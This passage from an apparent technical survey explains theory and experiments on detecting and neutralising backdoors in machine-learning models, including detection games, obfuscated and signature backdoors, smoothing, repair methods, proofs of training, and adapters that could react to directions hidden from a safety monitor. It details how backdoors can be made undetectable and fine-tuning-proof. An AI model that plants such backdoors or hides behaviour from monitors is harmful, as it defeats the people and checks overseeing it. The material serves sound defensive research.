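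Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a related result about adversarial inputs in general. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks in which a defender can withstand attackers that defeat every fixed model of limited size trained with the same amount of computation. The defender does this by computing further after seeing the attacker's questions, and the extra computation is only about the square root of that used in training, ignoring smaller factors. The tasks are artificial and allow many valid answers to each question, so the result shows only that computing after the input arrives can help.

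### A game about one input

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) ask when dynamic detection works against every possible backdoor. They describe a game played over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that map $n$ bits to 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture. The defender first commits to a detection method, which the attacker knows.

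1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker, who now knows $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger.
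5. The defender reads the function, draws as many random inputs with that function's answers as it likes, and accepts or rejects the input it received.

The defender wins if it accepts an ordinary input, rejects a trigger, or the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

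### Why the order of the moves matters

If attackers could choose the trigger, they would take two functions that agree on almost every input and use an input where the functions differ as the trigger. No one could tell from the two functions alone which was the original.

Even a random trigger doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing $f$. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions $\mathbb 1_a$, which output 1 on the input $a$ and 0 on all others. After seeing the trigger $x^*$, the attacker declares $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$ to be the original function and $\mathbb 1_b$, for a random $b$, to be the backdoored one. The original therefore has a special case at the trigger, which the backdoored function lacks, and the two disagree on only two of the $2^n$ inputs. The defender receives either $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$ with a fresh random input or $\mathbb 1_b$ with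 $x^*$. Either way, it sees a function whose single 1 is in a random place and an unrelated random input, so it can only guess.

In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to some $\mathbb 1_a$ before the random draw. $\mathbb 1_a$ then almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, and the only indicator function that outputs 1 there is $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$. The defender can reject every input that gets the answer 1. If the inputs are 20 random bits, this fails about one time in a million.

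### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for indicator functions, because they can give any one input either label but can never label two inputs 1. It is 2 for functions that output 1 on an interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere. These functions cannot shatter three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

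A class with a larger VC dimension generally takes more examples to learn. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing time and a class of VC dimension $d$, the highest confidence that any method can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

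where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender's success therefore approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. The exact constant is unknown, but the proof gives limits: some defender wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and none can guarantee more than $1-\frac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these numbers exceed one half.

The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes $d$ inputs that the class shatters, gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The attacker then labels each of the $d-1$ rare inputs by a fair coin toss. If one of these becomes the trigger, the attacker reverses its label and leaves the others alone, which is possible because the class shatters the set. The reversed label is still equally likely to be either value, so the defender can only guess.

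### Retraining and voting

To achieve the lower limit, the defender estimates what the original function would have output. It draws random examples from the function it received, trains a new function on them, and runs the new function on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. If the result differs from the received function's output, the defender rejects the input.

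The samples have to be small enough to miss the backdoor but large enough to learn from, which is possible when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Since $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the disagreements. A function trained on such a sample learns only from the original's behaviour, and the vote outweighs the few functions whose samples contain a disagreement.

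Voting cannot correct every mistake, because most of the retrained functions may be wrong on inputs that are hard to predict. The proof uses a learning method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. After seeing $m-1$ examples, this method errs on at most a fraction $d/m$ of inputs. With samples of the size above, these errors account for the term $15d\varepsilon$.

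Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the two functions disagree on one input in a million. Each sample then has 200,000 examples, and each retrained function errs on at most 0.5% of inputs. With 2,000 votes, the defender wrongly rejects at most about 1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. The defender wins at least 98.5% of games, and no defender can guarantee more than 99.95%. If the functions disagree on one input in ten thousand, the upper limit falls only to 95%, but the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

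Real triggers would be much rarer than in the game, where the defender has a 50% chance of receiving one. If ten of a million loan applications were triggers, this method would probably catch all ten but might also flag 10,000 honest applications. The bank would also have to train 2,000 models, although it hired a supplier to avoid training one itself. It could use the models' majority answer instead of the network's, which is close to the repair methods studied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

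The full version of *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes an alternative that doesn't train on samples. The defender picks a random function $h$ from the class, with probability proportional to $P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$. Here $f'$ is the function the defender received, $P$ is a prior distribution over the class, $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and $m$ controls how strongly the choice favours functions similar to $f'$. The defender rejects the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. This method has the same threshold of about $1/d$, with an extra logarithmic factor in the error. The research notes *MAD Agenda* use a similar idea to give each function a fixed blacklist, which contains the inputs on which most functions similar to it give a different answer.

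### Defenders with limited time

Haussler and colleagues' learning method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and $1/\delta$.

Any class that is easy to learn meets this definition. The standard model of learning is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in which an efficient learner takes labelled examples and, with high probability, finds a rule that is rarely wrong, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender can use such a learner in the voting method and keep the rest of the proof.

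The reverse is false. One counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions, each of which assigns a random bit to every input. An efficient learner cannot predict a random function on inputs it has not seen. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible $f^*$ and the defender can accept everything.

To make the defender's task less trivial, Christiano and colleagues let each function have one exception, written openly into its description. The attacker can now plant a trigger, and the defender can recognise it by checking whether an input is the exception. The class is still impossible to learn efficiently, but its functions are impractical because storing each one takes an exponentially large table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which a short key can generate, would give a practical version.

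### A punctured function hidden by obfuscation

A pseudorandom function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the function is *puncturable*, the keyholder can make a modified key that computes every output except the one at a chosen input. Someone with only the modified key cannot efficiently distinguish the missing output from random bits. Cryptographers can build puncturable pseudorandom functions from any one-way function.

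With these functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which hides how a circuit computes its outputs, Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function $C_K$ with key $K$. After seeing the trigger, the attacker punctures the key there and writes in the opposite answer:

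$$f^*=iO\left(x\mapsto\begin{cases}C_{K\{x^*\}}(x)&\text{if }x\ne x^*,\\ 1-C_K(x^*)&\text{if }x=x^*,\end{cases}\right)$$

where $K\{x^*\}$ is the punctured key.

Suppose, in a toy version with two input bits, that the original function outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the trigger is 10. The backdoored function outputs 1, 0, 1, 1. Both lists look like four coin tosses, so the changed output on 10 doesn't stand out.

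The proof compares both functions with a third, $\tilde f$, which uses the punctured key but has the correct answer hard-coded at $x^*$. Since $\tilde f$ computes the same function as $f$, iO makes their obfuscated circuits indistinguishable once the original circuits have equal size. Before obfuscation, $\tilde f$ and $f^*$ differ only in the hard-coded bit. That bit looks random to a defender without the original key, who therefore cannot tell the correct answer from its opposite. So no polynomial-time defender can distinguish $f$ from $f^*$ noticeably better than by guessing.

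A defender with unlimited computing time would have no difficulty, so only the lack of that time protects the attacker. If the inputs have 128 bits and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the VC dimension is at most a million. Since the two functions disagree on a single input, voting would fail with probability at most about $4\times10^{-32}$.

However, the attack in this construction depends on an original function whose answers follow no pattern, and such a function would be useless as a loan classifier. The proof of the voting method requires the original function to be learnable, but it doesn't use the assumption that the backdoored function belongs to the same class. So if a bank's learner can imitate the clean classifier almost perfectly from examples, voting detects a random trigger even in an obfuscated network.

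### Checking the depth of a decision tree

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit is checked next, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by checking $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and rejects the input if the path was too long.

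Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoored tree may disagree with the original on at most one input in ten billion. All inputs that follow the trigger's path in both trees get the same pair of conflicting answers as the trigger. If the paths ask $a$ and $b$ questions, these inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 34. In the original tree, fewer than 1% of random inputs have a path of 17 or more questions, because at most 1,000 leaves are that deep and each receives fewer than one input in 100,000. The trigger's original path therefore almost certainly has at most 16 questions, and its path in the backdoored tree has at least 18. A defender who rejects every input whose path has 17 or more questions is wrong less than 1% of the time.

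This defence needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone, although efficient methods exist for learners that can choose their queries. The proof assumes that the input bits are independent, but fields in a loan application, such as age and income, are correlated.

### Mechanistic defences

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses the way a function computes its answer. Their main example is the depth check, which qualifies because it never runs the tree on any other input. They hope to find similar defences for richer classes, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that an obvious generalisation fails.

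Read's example concerns formulas made of AND and OR gates. A defender might check whether any gate receives a combination of values that would be very unlikely on a random input. With four input bits, the original formula is $x_3x_4$, where writing two bits together means AND and $\vee$ means OR. The backdoored formula is

$$\bigl((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\bigr)\,x_3.$$

The backdoored formula simplifies to $x_1x_2x_3\vee x_3x_4$, which differs from the original only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. The same pattern works for any number of bits $n$, always with exactly one trigger. In the unsimplified formula, every gate receives every combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger produces no rare combination at any gate. The simplified formula exposes the trigger because the part $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}$ is true on only one input in $2^{n-1}$. A mechanistic defence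 may therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these circuits are not efficiently learnable, but it is not known whether they are efficiently defendable.

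Practical detectors already use a neural network's internal activity, but without such proofs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether a new input depends on the same parameters as a set of trusted examples. The defender needs the network's weights and the trusted examples, but doesn't need to know how the network was trained.

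Winer reports that ARC has mostly set aside its work on mechanistic anomaly detection for now. The aim is to notice when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture.

### How realistic is a random trigger?

The voting defence is weaker against real attackers, because they choose their triggers. In the example with 200,000 examples per sample, the vote may be wrong on up to about 2% of inputs. An attacker who could pick the trigger would choose one of these and escape detection almost every time. The keyholders in earlier sections also alter their inputs, so their triggers need not resemble draws from the distribution on which the defender retrains. The proof does not cover how the retrained models answer such inputs.

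ARC accepts that the random trigger is an artificial way to break the symmetry between the two functions, and especially unsuitable for AI systems that learn to deceive during training. It suggests other versions of the game that limit the attacker's computing power or let the defender see the attacker's computation. With the original key $K$, for example, the defender could compute $C_K(x^*)$ and see that the punctured function gives the wrong answer. Another version would require the original function to be learned from data and let the attacker alter some of it, as in ordinary data poisoning.

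*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) analyses a form of poisoning in which the attacker's rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels of the examples. If training on those examples produces a network that recognises new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a trigger detector. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn. Obfuscation is no longer an obstacle for the defender, because the attacker never writes the network's function directly.

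Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 poisoned triggers, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, as in a close relative of Learning With Errors, both sides' models stayed at about 50%.

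This argument assumes the defender already has thousands of labelled triggers, but a bank that has never seen an attack has none. Kaneko tried to find triggers by searching a backdoored model for inputs that activate the backdoor. The search worked when a trigger had to contain up to eight particular strings at once, but usually failed with ten. The result also concerns only rules that generalise to new triggers. With the rule that nobody could learn, the attacker's models still reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples, so an attacker who needs only one working trigger could reuse a memorised one.

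## Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

A bank can also skip the search for backdoors and triggers, and treat every network so that a backdoor would no longer work. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They borrow the comparison from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. The bank can treat the finished network, or it can control the training so closely that nobody can plant a backdoor.

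### Averaging over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* replaces a network's answer to an input with its average answer to many noisy copies of that input. If $h$ outputs a score between −1 and 1, the smoothed network is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbf E_{t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\left[h(x+t)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise added to each input value. Two inputs that lie close together have almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averages are also close. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

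$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This holds for every $h$, including one that an attacker designed. If the bank knows how far a trigger can be from the original input, it can choose a $\sigma$ much larger than that distance, so that the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same score. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 noisy copies, however many values the input has.

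Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error. The bank doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, because it can measure the smoothed network's accuracy on held-out data.

At realistic sizes, the guarantee covers only very small changes to the input. In an example by Goldwasser and colleagues, $L$ is $d^{-3/4}$, the network's average error is $\varepsilon$, and setting $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$ keeps the smoothed error below $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 input values that are each 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is 1, and the theorem guarantees that the score changes by at most 1/4 only within a distance of 0.065. Flipping a single value moves the input by 1. To cover one flip, the input would need about 560 million values. A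 direct calculation lowers the constant from $e\sqrt2\approx3.8$ to about 0.8, but covering one flip would still take about a million values.

Smoothing can work much better than its guarantee. Even light noise disables the plain signature backdoor, because a single wrong bit invalidates the signature. But an attacker who expects noise can use an error-correcting code. A crude one could write each of 256 signature bits in 101 places and have the network take the majority. Noise that flips a fifth of the places would then spoil fewer than one trigger in ten million. The signature would also take up 25,856 of the 150,528 values in the colour picture from the earlier example, so the trigger would differ more from the original picture. The bank can add more noise, but the attacker can respond with a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the noise needed to stop the backdoor might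 leave the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes a more general way to defeat smoothing. An attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the network's answers throughout a small region around it. Ordinary inputs almost never fall in that region, so accuracy barely changes. But nearly all the noisy copies of the target fall inside it, so the average of the network's answers on them is also wrong.

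The cosine backdoor seems to resist smoothing without any preparation, though Collins and colleagues did not test this. Random steps much shorter than its key already flip about half the labels, so noise wide enough to hide the key would probably bring the smoothed score close to zero for every input.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Further training on the bank's own data would usually leave the signature backdoor in place. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier rejects every example. Small changes to the verifier's weights usually don't alter this, so they don't affect the loss and gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged.

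Goldwasser and colleagues prove a much broader theorem. Anyone can rewrite any network with a yes-or-no output as one that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever data and loss the bank uses. The new network is about three times as large and has one more layer. It contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5. Since the three copies always agree, the sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same output. Small changes to this unit's weights therefore have no effect either. Every derivative is zero, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

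The theorem shows that a bank cannot rely on fine-tuning to clean a network of unknown origin, but it gives little evidence about whether fine-tuning would clean a normal one. The proof uses units that jump from 0 to 1. Such jumps have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which is why people don't train networks made of them by gradient descent. The theorem also doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the output. A bank that saw no weight move during fine-tuning would also know that something was wrong, and could then find the three copies, delete two of them and replace the jumps with smooth units.

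The cosine backdoor's triggers depend on precise values in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make this backdoor survive further training, and Collins and colleagues did not test this.

### Repairing answers without looking for errors

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* revives an idea from the 1980s, when theorists studied how to get reliable answers from a program that is only usually right. Suppose that a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 1,000, which means that it keeps only the last three digits. It is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

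$$C(x,y)=P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

The correct answer to 370 + 850 modulo 1000 is 220. If $u$ is 500, the inner calls should return 870 and 350, and the outer call should add them to get 220. It doesn't matter whether $P$ is wrong on 370 + 850, because $C$ almost never calls $P$ on that sum.

All three calls are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. The user repeats the procedure with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, without checking $P$ for errors. After 101 rounds, the probability that most answers are wrong is about 1%, and after 301 rounds it is a few in 100,000.

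This version would not stop an attacker, who can choose where the errors go. A program that fails whenever the first number is 370 is wrong on only one input in a thousand, but it gets the first call wrong every time someone adds a number to 370. To work, a defence has to query the network on inputs that look ordinary, whichever input the attacker is targeting. The network must then get most of these queries right, or the bank would notice its poor accuracy. Smoothing lacks this protection because all of its noisy copies lie close to the targeted input.

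Under the paper's standard, a repair succeeds if the result is essentially the same whichever accurate network the supplier delivered. In the strictest version, the distribution of repaired models must be within a negligible total variation distance of a distribution that depends only on the data. The repaired model can still make mistakes, but the attacker cannot influence which ones. The repair must also require fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard the delivered model and train its own.

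A *global* repair produces a whole new model, whereas a *local* repair produces only the answer for one input, which can be much cheaper.

### Labels made of a few parities

The global repair applies to inputs made of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, with all combinations equally likely. A *parity* is the product of some of these values, and every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the majority of three values is

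$$\tfrac12\left(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3\right).$$

A function is *Fourier-heavy* with threshold $\tau$ if every parity in its sum has a weight of size at least $\tau$. The majority function qualifies with $\tau=1/2$.

Suppose a bank should approve a loan whenever at least two of three yes-or-no criteria hold, and the application form has a thousand other yes-or-no fields. The supplier's classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, which the attacker chooses. These errors can shift a parity's weight by at most 0.02, so the four parities that make up the correct rule keep weights of at least 0.48 in size, and every other parity has a weight of at most 0.02. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, finds the four heavy parities by querying the classifier. The bank then discards the classifier and estimates the four weights from its own labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate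 classifier leads to the same list of parities, so nothing else that the supplier put into the network carries over.

The repair is most useful when the true labels depend on parities of up to about $\log_2 n$ values, as they do for decision trees of that depth. It takes polynomial time, whereas the known general method for learning such functions from random examples takes time of order $n^{\log n}$, and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists. However, $\tau$ can be as small as $2/n$, and the theorem requires an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. With a thousand input values, that is about three errors in 100 million, and the bank would need over 100 million labelled examples to confirm that rate. The bound on shifted weights used in the loan example suggests that an error rate of $\tau/12$, or one in 6,000, would be enough for yes-or-no labels.

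### Labels that are nearly linear or polynomial

For real-valued inputs, the paper gives local repairs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a ball or another convex region, and the true labels are close to a linear function. To find the label of an input $x^*$, the bank draws a random point $x$ and picks another point $x'$ on the line from $x^*$ through $x$. It asks the network about $x$ and $x'$, then extends the line through the two answers back to $x^*$. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. The bank chooses $x'$ by a rule that makes each point, taken on its own, a typical input.

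Small errors grow during the extension. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. If $x^*$ is at the centre, the two points might be at 98% and 99% of the radius. If the network's answers there are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result at the centre is off by about 2. In general the error grows by a factor of order $n$, and within that margin the attacker can still choose the answer. A refined version assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless. It uses labelled examples to measure the attacker's systematic bias and subtract it, which lowers the growth factor to about $n^{9/10}$.

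The basic repair needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. But fitting a linear function is already easy, so a bank with such simple data would hardly need an outside supplier.

Polynomials of degree $k$ work the same way, with $k+1$ points on each line and an error that grows by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$. For $n=100$ and $k=2$, this factor is 160,000, ignoring constants. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable when recovering the true value. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial $1-\|x\|^2$ equals 1 at the centre but about 0.02 at a typical point. A network that always answers 0 is therefore accurate to within a few hundredths on nearly every input, whether the true labels are all 0 or follow this polynomial.

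### Why the bank has to assume something about the labels

All these repairs infer the right answer at one input from answers at others, so they assume the true labels follow a pattern the bank knows about. The bank can measure the network's accuracy, so that isn't an assumption in the same sense.

One can't avoid such assumptions altogether. If the labels are completely random, a query reveals one label and nothing about the rest, so it is no more useful than a labelled example. Vitaly Feldman proved more generally in 2009 that querying the labelling function doesn't make learning substantially more efficient when the learner knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed. This is because the learner can always treat its sample as the whole population and answer every query from it.

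If the supplier is honest and the network is perfect, repairing it amounts to learning the true labels with the help of queries. By Feldman's theorem, this is in general no easier than learning them from examples, so a repair that is easier than retraining must exploit something specific about the data. This argument covers repairs that only query the network. The paper leaves open whether reading the weights would help and which patterns in real data a repair could exploit. The existing repairs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a ball or made of independent random bits. Loan applications are neither, so a bank could not yet use these repairs as they stand.

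### Proving that the training was honest

A bank that can prescribe the data and the training procedure could instead ask the supplier to prove that it followed them. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that the delivered weights are the output of a given computation, and the bank can check such a proof with much less work than repeating the training. A supplier that had added a signature backdoor could not produce the proof, because the prescribed training would not have added the signature verifier.

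The cosine backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues would still work, since they tamper only with the random numbers in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that those numbers have not been tampered with either.

The simplest defence is for the bank to supply the random numbers as part of the input. It should send plain random bits and specify how to turn them into weights, so that the supplier has nothing left to choose.

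Alternatively, the supplier could prove that it drew the numbers correctly. The proof would have to cover how the numbers were generated, because tampered numbers pass every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues don't specify how such a proof would work.

The remaining option is for several servers to generate the numbers together with a coin-flipping protocol, which Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once every server has committed, they reveal their strings and combine them, writing a 1 in each position where an odd number of strings have a 1. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If at least one server is honest, the others had to choose their strings without knowing its string, so the result is random. The protocol also needs a rule for a server that works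 out the result before revealing its own string and then refuses to reveal it.

Certified randomness takes away the supplier's key, but the networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues still contain collisions.

A supplier that also chooses the training data can still plant a backdoor through the labels. However, by Kaneko's argument, a defender with enough labelled triggers could learn to recognise that backdoor.

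All of this helps a bank that knows how to train the network but lacks the computers. But many customers hire a supplier because they don't know the right procedure. A proof that the supplier ran a certain program does little to protect them if the supplier also wrote the program, which might, for example, contain a table of "recommended" starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work.

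### What proofs of training cost

Proving that someone trained a network correctly is much harder than proving that a finished network gave a certain answer, because training runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next, and often uses random numbers, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Most existing systems produce zero-knowledge proofs, which also keep the weights and data secret. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the published performance figures for four of them: zkPoT, Kaizen, ZKAudit and Confidential-DPproof.

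| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s per iteration | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s per iteration | 0.006 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |

An iteration is one update of the weights. Proving one iteration takes 882 seconds for a network that is tiny by current standards, so proving 10,000 would take 102 days.

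Some systems are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL, which uses graphics processors, needs less than a second per update for a network with ten million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a network of the same size. At the first rate, 10,000 updates would take about three hours, and at the second, several days. In the *Framework* paper's one direct comparison with ordinary running time, the VeriML system took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that normally takes 1.5 seconds, for a small image classifier.

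For language models, the approach that takes the least computation is to prove only the fine-tuning, and to restrict it to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on the adapter's size. At 17 seconds per step, one machine would take about two days to prove 10,000 steps in sequence. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds. But the proof does not cover the original model, so it cannot rule out a backdoor already in it.

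Liang and colleagues consider it "prohibitively expensive" to prove the full training of a large language model. Their system proves only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separately measured parts. The proof prevents a developer from swapping models or tuning the weights to the test. It does not protect against an undetectable backdoor, because a backdoored model scores about the same as a clean one.

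### Proving a restriction instead

A supplier can more usefully prove guarantees about the finished network, and *Certified but Private* (2026) shows how to do this with bound propagation without revealing the weights. The proofs took 45 to 116 seconds for small classifiers of handwritten digits. A customer who can only query a network cannot detect a signature backdoor, but a supplier who planted one could not prove that the answer stays the same under every input change within the trigger's distance. The limits on robustness proofs still apply, so the supplier has to train the network with such a proof in mind.

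*ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proves a restriction on what an adapter can read. In its setting, an operator watches a language model's internal values with a safety monitor that sees only certain combinations of them, given by a public matrix $M$. The monitor cannot see a change $\delta$ with $M\delta=0$, but an adapter could still react to it. Looking for suspicious adapters doesn't help, because honest ones also use these invisible directions, which make up 640 of the 768 dimensions in the small language model GPT-2.

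So Dahlem and Vieira require the supplier to build the adapter in a way that rules this out. An adapter of the common type multiplies the internal values by a small matrix $A$ and then by another matrix $B$. The supplier must choose $A$ so that

$$A=CM$$

for some matrix $C$. If $M\delta=0$, then $A\delta=CM\delta=0$, so the adapter cannot react to anything that is invisible to the monitor. Suppose the monitor sees the first two of three values. The row $A=(2,-1,0)$ is allowed, with $C=(2,-1)$. The row $(2,-1,3)$ reads the third value, and no $C$ produces it. The supplier proves in zero knowledge that a suitable $C$ exists, which takes 6 to 48 seconds, and the customer checks the proof in under 0.35 seconds. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, the restricted adapters were 98% to 99% as useful as unrestricted ones.

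This is consistent with the undetectability theorems because the certificate does not distinguish backdoored adapters from clean ones. A clean adapter built in the usual way would also fail the check. An adapter that passes may still respond to a secret pattern in the directions the monitor observes, and the monitor may not recognise the pattern. The certificate also covers only the adapter, so any backdoor in the underlying model remains.

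Developers can also build in a limit on how quickly each layer's output changes as its input changes. A tight enough limit rules out triggers that flip the answer with a small change to the input. But it doesn't hinder the keyholder in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, where the key produces collisions.

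## Whether realistic training could produce such networks

The strongest guarantees of undetectability so far concern networks that few people use, such as a single hidden layer of random weights or an obfuscated circuit. A bank would more likely buy a deep network trained in the usual way. A dishonest supplier might be able to plant an equally well-hidden backdoor in such a network. Whether ordinary training could produce one without an attacker is a separate question, which depends on what gradient descent tends to learn.

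### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

Since 2025, three groups have adapted the ideas of Goldwasser and colleagues to standard image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* uses digital signatures, Choudhary and colleagues hide a sparse secret in the weights, and Eggen and colleagues amplify a direction the network has already learned. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and for vision transformers.

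| Backdoor | Network | Accuracy, clean → backdoored | Triggers that work | Same triggers on the clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | ResNet-18 | 92.3% → 92.3% | 99.2% | 7.7% |
| Sparse secret | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| Sparse secret | Vision transformer | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| Learned direction, deer to horse | ResNet-18 | 94% → 89% | 90% | 64% |
| Learned direction, car to truck | Vision transformer | 95% → 94% | 95% | 91% |

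In the first row, any wrong answer counts as a success. In the other rows, the network must give the class the attacker chose.

Under the 2022 guarantee, customers who can only query the network cannot detect the signature backdoor from the network's answers if the signature scheme is secure. The guarantee does not cover how long the answers take. In the experiments, reading and checking the signature with Dilithium2, a post-quantum signature scheme, took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 itself, so a customer who timed the answers might notice the backdoor.

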